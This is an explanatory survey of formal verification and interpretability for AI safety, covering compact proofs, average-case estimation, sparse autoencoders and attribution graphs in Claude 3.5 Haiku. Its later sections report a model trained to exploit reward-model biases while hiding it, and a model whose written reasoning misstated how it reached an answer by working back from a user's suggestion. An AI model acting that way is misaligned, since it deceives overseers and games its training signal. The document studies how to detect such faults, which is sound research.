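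Researchers have also started to apply verifiers to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts in a transformer, for the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Each test used 480 attention calculations from five samples of text. These limits don't apply to what the whole model writes. Other work uses verifiers to check how closely a more readable replacement network matches the part of a model it imitates.

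Another idea is to replace the model with something that existing methods can analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a verifier which can only query a model may have to try every permitted text, and there are far too many. It proposes approximating the model by a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads one token at a time and multiplies weights as it moves between states. Established methods can prove properties of such machines.

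In one approach, researchers rewrite one attention layer as a calculation that keeps running totals as it reads the tokens. They then tabulate the model's outputs for many combinations of a beginning and an ending, and use the patterns in the table to construct an automaton. A statistical test on samples of text can check whether an automaton is close enough to a model.

This falls far short of verifying a chatbot. The construction covers only one layer, and the last token must be specified in advance, so each possible last token requires a different calculation. The table needs a row for every text up to a chosen length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion texts of length two. The test is also statistical, so the model might occasionally produce a harmful text even if the automaton provably never does.

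### What should the proof say?

Many of the competition's benchmarks concern small pixel changes, which are easy to specify. A pedestrian detector could pass all of these checks and still fail to detect anyone in a wheelchair.

Some benchmarks add another network to try to capture a property closer to what engineers care about. In one, an image generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the request over a small range of settings, or find a counterexample. The winning verifier settled 20 of the 21 cases, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. This property is about vehicles instead of pixels, but it covers only pictures that the generator can draw, which may not include fog.

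Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to go much further. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for very capable AI systems, whose failures could be catastrophic, and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees about effects on the world. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
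- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's parameters. An AI system that nobody can follow might propose a plan or a simple controller together with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof before anything runs. Finding a proof can be extremely hard even when checking it is easy, so this would use the AI's abilities without relying on its honesty.

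Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as the model behind them is accurate. He thinks nobody can model the most worrying threats well enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to predict its effects on the human body, which would also require accurate measurements of the starting conditions that are often impossible to get. He also doesn't expect AI to solve these problems soon enough to help. In online discussions, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer at Anthropic, has similarly doubted that proofs can establish the safety of AI systems that act in the open world.

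Supporters of the programme accept that the guarantee depends on the world model, but reply that engineers already design bridges and aircraft using approximate models, with safety margins to allow for the errors. A world model can likewise predict a range of outcomes instead of just one. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they differ. People can also choose properties that are easier to prove. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list requires no model of the human body, although somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list.

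These replies are convincing for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers can measure and describe. ACAS Xu nearly fits that description, but even its proofs cover only the advice it gives. Whether the aircraft collide also depends on the sensors and on how the aircraft respond. The replies are much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant used by millions of people. Its world model would have to include how people react to what it writes, and a safe fallback is little use if someone has already read the harmful advice. Nobody has yet produced a world model or a safety specification for such an assistant.

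## Does knowing how a network works make guarantees cheaper?

A verifier can split a network's behaviour into cases without anyone understanding the network, but someone who knows how the network does its task might be able to skip most of those cases. Two lines of research have measured how much computation this kind of knowledge saves. In one, researchers turned an explanation of a tiny network into a proof of its accuracy that took about four million times less computation than trying every input. In the other, researchers estimated a network's average output from its parameters, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs. Unlike the proof, this estimate is not a guarantee. Neither method works yet on models as large as the ones people use.

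### A network that picks the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a very simple transformer, with one attention layer and no ReLU units, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to try them all. The researchers trained 151 copies with different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. Over all inputs, the copies were right 99.92% of the time on average.

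The researchers then worked out from the parameters how the network does this, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. Attention gives each of the four numbers a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A number's share is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and the score rises by about 1.24 whenever the number goes up by 1. So 30 gets about 3.4 times the share of 29. For the input 30, 29, 29, 29, the share of 30 is 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%. For 30, 5, 29, 12, it is about 77%.

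Each number also contributes a list of 64 values, one for every possible answer. The network adds up the four lists, weighted by the shares, and outputs the answer with the highest total. The highest value in a number's list is usually the one for that number, so the network in effect copies whatever it attends to. The copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, as in about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers has little effect on the output. When the researchers removed the part that lets attention depend on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

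### What the explanation saves

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 30, the last is 12, and the other two are 29 and 5. A mixture of 29 and 5 can't do more harm than filling both places with the worse of the two. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations, and the proof looks up most of the arithmetic in tables that it calculates once. It needs 2²⁵ (about 34 million) operations and shows that the accuracy is at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy because the proof assumes the worst order of the numbers and counts an input as wrong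 if any of its simplified versions fails.

To check fewer than 64³ combinations, a proof has to treat many numbers together. The network puts little attention weight on numbers far below the largest, so the shorter proofs assume the most harmful number in that group. They also take the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker.

For example, suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. If y = 1, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. If y = 2, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9. But the two parts have their worst values, 0 and −1, at different values of y, so adding those values gives a lower bound of −1, which doesn't show that the right answer wins. Moving the second part's average for each y (10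 or 0) into the first part fixes this. The first part is then 10 for both values of y, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound is the correct 9. This trick raised the accuracy that one short proof could guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table shows average results for six of them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
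|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Treat small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Same, with a cheaper check of the error | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The first step cuts the proof from 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²⁵, a factor of about four million, and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The next step cuts the operations by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guarantee almost nothing.

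### Counting what the explanation leaves out

The last column of the table counts the unexplained dimensions each proof leaves, meaning the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions were true. Trying every input requires no assumptions, so the description has to list 64 output values for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The second proof assumes that the network consists of separate parts for attention, copying and a minor direct route from the last number to the output. Three 64-by-64 tables and two 4-by-64 tables then describe the network's behaviour completely, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

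One of these tables gives the attention score for each pairing of a last number with a number to attend to. According to the explanation, the last number doesn't affect the score, so a list of 64 scores should be able to replace the 4,096 in the table. This is nearly true, since the main pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next. By contrast, Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to handle the copying table without calculating all of it, partly because they didn't understand how the parameters produce the copying.

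In general, shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, which fits the idea that understanding makes a proof short. But this measure counts only how much an explanation claims, and the guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern.

### Why small errors add up to useless bounds

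The attention table is the product of several smaller tables of parameters. Simplifying the product introduces only a small error, but calculating it is one of the steps to avoid when shortening a proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller table separately, the largest error they could not rule out was orders of magnitude bigger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

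A made-up network shows how this happens. Suppose every layer has 100 units, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and each number entering the first layer is off by 0.01. Each unit adds up 100 errors of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is about 0.001 × √100 = 0.01, the same size as the error in each input. If they all have the same sign, the total is 0.1. A proof has to allow for this larger error unless someone can rule it out. After four layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the proof has to allow for an error of 100.

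Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability will not solve the problem, because showing that they cancel would require doing all the arithmetic.

### Longer inputs and other tasks

A graphics processor can do 2⁴⁷ operations in seconds, so for four numbers the short proof saves far less time than it took to invent. The savings matter more for longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof that took 2²⁵ operations for four numbers runs in under two minutes for 20. It guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average, while the true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

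Sampling also takes little compute, but it has a small risk of giving a badly wrong result. The proof avoids that risk, apart from the effects of rounding, which the researchers leave for later. The proof also sets a separate limit for each group of inputs, so the same calculation gives a guarantee for any other mix of those groups.

Most networks also have hidden units such as ReLUs, which are harder to summarise than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with 512 ReLU units that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained the rest of the network, which represents numbers as angles, but could describe the ReLU layer only by listing what it does for every input.

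Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, as in school calculus, with each unit contributing one rectangle. When the inputs are a and b, the area for a possible answer c is

⅔ × cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is a constant that training sets. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on its sample point is off by at most w²/2. For instance, a hundred equal rectangles covering a full circle would be off by at most 0.2 in total, compared with a largest possible area of 0.67. The real units are less evenly spaced, but the same method limits their error without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues count such a limit as meaningful if it is smaller than the average area. This is a low bar, and passing it doesn't prove that the network gives the right answers.

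### Using proofs to test explanations

A failed proof can show that an explanation is incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, such as "swap the first two" followed by "move everything one place to the left". There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had explained these networks differently, and it wasn't clear which explanation was right.

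Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third explanation and turned it into a proof. The proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The explanation is symmetric, so running this network on one pair gives the right answer's lead for every pair. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the idealised lead is 5 and these differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof would not show whether the real network is right on that pair.

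The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but roughly 0% for about half. Many of the networks where it failed did not work as the explanation claimed. In some, the explanation required a quantity to be the same across a group of units, but it varied. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

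This is a stricter test than a common alternative, in which researchers change part of a network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran that alternative test on a network that could not fit the earlier explanation, and the results still supported the explanation. But a useless bound doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the researchers may have lost too much when they turned it into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and finds compact proofs promising. Jaburi helped develop the proof for rearrangements, so this verdict isn't independent.

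### Estimating an average without samples

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid accumulating errors is to calculate what is typical instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded their work, has pursued this idea. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its parameters, without running it on any of those inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of failure.

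The method describes how the values in each layer are distributed, using numbers called cumulants. For a single quantity X with mean μ and variance v, the first four are

- first: μ
- second: v, the average of (X − μ)²
- third: the average of (X − μ)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is
- fourth: the average of (X − μ)⁴, minus 3v², which mostly reflects how common extreme values are

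Several quantities together also have mixed cumulants, such as the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so the first few are enough to describe a distribution close to a bell curve.

The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes those of each layer in turn. This is similar to how a verifier passes ranges through a network, except that the method tracks averages and spreads instead of lowest and highest values.

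Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network computes

z = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), output = ReLU(z)

Each of the first two units has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The means cancel and the variances add, so z has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If z followed a bell curve, the average of ReLU(z) would be 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because z, which is exactly zero a quarter of the time, isn't very close to a bell curve. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

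With 100 units in the first layer, half added and half subtracted, the simple estimate would be only about 0.1% too high. Sums of many unrelated quantities roughly follow a bell curve, so the method works best on wide networks.

Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, about 65,000 entries in its covariance table and about 16.8 million in its table of third-order cumulants. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found a compact way to store the largest table. The Center described the general approach in 2022, but several essential details are new. One is to calculate each unit's variance separately from the covariances between units, because the approximation that works for pairs of different units is poor for a unit paired with itself. In a test without the new details, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

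### How it compares with sampling

For random networks with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method eventually needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same average error. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, and they expect it to extend to ReLU.

They also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions usually beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes by more than 100. With two hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of about 1,000. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

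These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code. Better code would probably remove much of the slowdown.

The advantage is more interesting for rare events. The researchers changed the last step of the networks to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then compared their method with sampling that used about as much computation, enough for 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of two in a million, that many samples will contain it only about 1% of the time. Sampling therefore usually gives an estimate of zero, and otherwise gives one about 90 times too high. For probabilities around this size, the new method's typical error was under 30%. It remained the best of the methods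 tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

One rival method used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the last step, then calculated the probability from those. It did better than plain sampling but worse than calculating the cumulants from the weights. So part of the gain over plain sampling comes from using the shape of the distribution instead of counting events, and part comes from avoiding samples.

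### From random networks to trained ones

The tested networks had random parameters and did nothing useful. Every network starts out random, so the Alignment Research Center compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder step that has to follow. Training can create specific relationships between many units, which the first few cumulants don't capture. The Center proposes giving the method "advice" about which relationships to track and updating that advice after every training step, but nobody has yet shown how to do this.

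In a small experiment, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16, using their estimate of the error instead of measuring it on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the trained network became less random.

Another problem is that the method's error grows with the number of layers, while sampling's does not. The method also needs a known formula for how the inputs are distributed, in this case independent bell curves. Such a formula might exist for a board game or a simulator, but nobody has one for photographs or for what people type into a chatbot.

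The Center still hopes to extend the approach to any trained network. In 2025, its post *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states it as the claim that for any network design and level of precision, some method that works from the parameters does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture a broader version that would cover trained networks, provided the method can use a record of the training. They admit that this is bold, because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

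*Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's research, reports that methods using a trained model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Sampling that concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still. The team has since moved to random networks, where it can prove more.

If the programme succeeded, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was low enough. Ordinary training can't do this for a failure that never occurs in the training examples. An estimate from the parameters would also avoid the problem of models that can detect tests, because it wouldn't involve a test. The estimate would still depend on having the right distribution of inputs.

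### A guarantee for one network or an average over many

For the made-up network with weights of 0.1 and −0.1, a compact proof has to allow for an error of 100 because it can't rule one out. An average-case estimate puts the error at about 0.01 because most sets of random weights would give about that much. If training, or someone acting in bad faith, had arranged the weights so that the errors all had the same sign, the proof would still be correct, but the estimate could be too low by a factor of 10,000 with nothing to warn the user.

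The theorem about the estimates likewise bounds only the average error over random networks. The estimates could be far off for a few networks, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. This is a serious problem for approving one particular model, though it hardly matters for research on typical networks. The Center's plan therefore includes an estimator that remains accurate against adversaries, which doesn't exist yet.

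A compact proof about a useful trained model would require an accurate explanation of nearly everything that affects the property being proved, across many layers, and a way to show that leftover errors cancel. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether interpretability can provide these for larger models. Proving something about one narrow mechanism inside a model might be more realistic than proving the model's overall accuracy, but the proof would cover only that mechanism.

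The estimates don't need an explanation that a person can follow, which could make them easier to extend to large models. The method would need to handle trained parameters, deeper networks and inputs known only from examples. It would probably also need the training record, which outsiders rarely have. Someone would also have to establish how far to trust an estimate for a single model. Sampling can help check this for common events, but not for the very rare ones that are the main reason to use the method.

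## How much of a large language model can be read from its internals?

Nobody can explain a large language model completely enough for a compact proof, but researchers can explain parts of one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's commercial models arrived at particular words. They estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to work with a more readable replacement network, which can differ from the model in important ways. Such partial explanations can expose a fault, but finding no fault this way is weak evidence that a model has none.

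### Separating features that share units

Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has units. In the earlier example, two units represented cats, cars and clocks as the arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A sparse autoencoder is trained to recover the three features from the values of the two units.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the numbers inside a model. In a transformer, these are usually the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its results. If h is this list, the autoencoder computes

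f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f contains one number for each feature, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features. About 74 of these were active at a time in the tests that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes.

So few are active because training lowers two things at once: the difference between h and ĥ, and a penalty for using features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the penalty

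λ × tanh(c × d × a)

for each feature, where a is how active the feature is, d is the size of its output weights, and λ and c are settings. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is, and the total penalty roughly counts the active features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild h from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything.

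Suppose training sets the weights in both steps to the three arrows and the constants to zero. The first step then applies the earlier tests for a cat, a car and a clock. For a car, f is (0, 1, 0), and the second step returns the original (−0.5, 0.87) exactly.

If a cat and a car are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car tests each give only 0.5, as before. The right two features are active, but the second step returns (0.25, 0.43), half of h. Many autoencoders replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs zero unless its input is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, both features would be off, and someone looking only at the features would conclude that neither a cat nor a car was present.

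Researchers have to name a real model's features themselves. They look at the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common, or ask another language model to do it. Ameisen and colleagues found that they made many mistakes this way. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on every pair of small numbers, but nobody can check a feature about harmful requests on every possible input.

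A sensible label also doesn't prove that a model uses the feature. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a study in which autoencoders trained on models with random parameters scored about as well on automatic tests of readability as those trained on real models. In another study it cites, autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features.

### Tracing a circuit

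An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model calculates it. Researchers use transcoders to study the calculation. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. A transcoder has the same equations as an autoencoder, but it is trained to match the MLP's output instead of its own input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the calculation from feature to feature.

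Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer.

The replacement is not accurate enough to use in place of the original model. For a small model with 18 layers, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which included only prompts where the original was right but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a replacement with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

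To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at each layer to make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which is how much each token attends to each earlier one. The corrected network gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections apply only to that prompt.

With the attention pattern fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. Each earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by a weight. In a made-up example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might get 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 2 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from a correction. Half of the total then comes from "Texas", and a sixth comes from the correction, which nobody can interpret.

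An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows. Even the graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and about 80% of the explained behaviour. The graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand to make it readable.

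The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", and the graph contained a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the "Texas" step. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

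Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their transcoder lacked the right features.

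The graphs can also show that a model's written reasoning is misleading. In one case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but according to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, not by calculating a cosine. The graph showed this from a single conversation. A tester who suspected it could also have found it without a graph, because changing the user's suggested answer changed the model's result.

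The example closest to a safety audit used a model with a planted fault. Other researchers had trained it on documents describing the supposed biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model would end a poem with a verse about the poem itself, or tell someone who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime.

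Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would begin the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%, and the share of 50 sampled answers about law schools that mentioned 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%. The features contributed less to the model's tendency to put chocolate in recipes, which came mainly from features for ordinary ingredients.

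These features were unexpectedly active in every conversation, and someone testing only the model's answers would probably not have discovered this. But the researchers already knew about the fault and had the documents describing it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they also had a clear guess about the misleading reasoning before they looked. These cases therefore don't show how often the method would find an unknown fault.

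### Why most prompts resist explanation

The estimate of a quarter is rough because it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and on what they found satisfying. They say that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Many failures come from copying the attention pattern. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the graph traces its answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model picked that option, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens, so one could divide the score among the pairs. A later extension of the method does this, but with about 235 active features per token, there are about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens.

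The replacement is also likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that most interest safety auditors. In one example, the model refused a prompt that asked for a program to steal passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every point in that part of the graph was a correction. The transcoder's training data presumably contained little text like this.

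The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be important to the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names turn them off. Explaining why the model invented an answer may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature stayed off, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to search. Lindsey and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person.

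Some features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower. An alarm based on a single "harmful request" feature could therefore miss requests that activate a closely related feature instead.

The replacement may also reach the right output in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the features in both and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The cross-layer design may contribute to this. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer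 version reduced this to a few features at the start, which is easier to read but wrong if the model builds up the answer gradually.

### Do the features survive a synonym?

If features show what a text is about, most of them should stay active when somebody rewords the text. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff tested this for five model families in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. In each sentence, they chose a word with several meanings and recorded the 20 most active features at that word. They then changed the text before that word by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

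They drew a box in the residual stream around the points for the different wordings, as in the sentence-classifier benchmark. A program then searched the box for the point at which the fewest of the 20 features survived, rather than simply counting the features that survived in the new sentences.

The table shows roughly how many of the top 20 features survived, averaged over the layers of each model. The published figures are overlap scores, which divide the number of features on both top-20 lists by the number on at least one list. If 12 features survive, for example, the score is 12/28, or 0.43.

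| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 15 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 16 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 16 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 16 | 10 |
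| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 13 | 7 |

These results are less damning than they look because most points in the box probably don't correspond to any real sentence, as with the sentence classifiers. The paper's main example is a request to explain how "someone" could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. The box created by changing "someone" to "somebody" contains a point where all four biological features drop out of the top eight. But a program chose that point to suppress those features, so the example doesn't establish that the sentence with "somebody" has the same effect.

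Some change in the features is also appropriate. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the sentences in which one word was replaced with a synonym, and an accurate description of the model's calculation should change when the calculation does. A replacement that always showed the same 20 features would be useless, even though it would get a perfect overlap score.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured accuracy. They used a verifier to find a bound, δ, on the error in each number of the replacement's output, valid everywhere in the box. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, δ was typically below 1, which is similar to the differences that rewording causes in the model itself. In later layers, δ was much larger. A direct search also found larger errors there, so loose proofs were not the only reason.

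They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with the calculated ranges included in the loss, a technique that developers also use to make image networks easier to verify. This lowered the proven limit on the error by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the limit was still about 50 for a typical sentence, even though a typical box extended only about 0.7 from its centre. In a separate test with boxes extending only 0.01 in each direction, retraining raised the limit from 11 to 30.

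The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20 by showing that fewer than 20 other features can reach that feature's lowest value in the box. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features passed this test.

Ladner and Althoff think the likely reason is that GPT-2 itself is fragile. The 21% figure gives this some support, but the model kept its prediction for the other 79%. The verifier also bounds each feature separately, so it may fail to prove that some of the missing features survive even when they do. Two or three is therefore a minimum for this one layer of GPT-2, and the true number could be much higher.

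### Finding a circuit that provably matches

Another approach is to study the original network instead of a replacement and look for a circuit, a small part that does a task without the rest. Researchers usually remove one component at a time, for example by setting its output to zero, and leave it out if the network's outputs on some sample inputs barely change.

The result may hold only for those inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check it on every input within a small distance of them. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and use the verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They leave a component out of the circuit only if the proof succeeds without it.

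They compared the two methods on image networks, using 100 batches of images for each dataset and finding one circuit per batch:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held for all nearby inputs | Components, sampled | Components, proven | Time for the proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, ten categories | 46.5% | 16 | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 13 | 16 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 29 | 30 | 17 minutes |
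| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 6 | 7 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed for some input close to the tested ones. The proven circuits never failed this way and were only slightly larger. Many published circuits were checked only on samples, so these results are a reason to doubt how widely those circuits apply. However, the networks in this comparison were small, and nobody has repeated it on a large language model.

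Even a circuit that matches perfectly may not be the right explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It uses XOR, an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has six components:

- A outputs x₂.
- B and C both output x₁.
- D and E both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- F always outputs 0.

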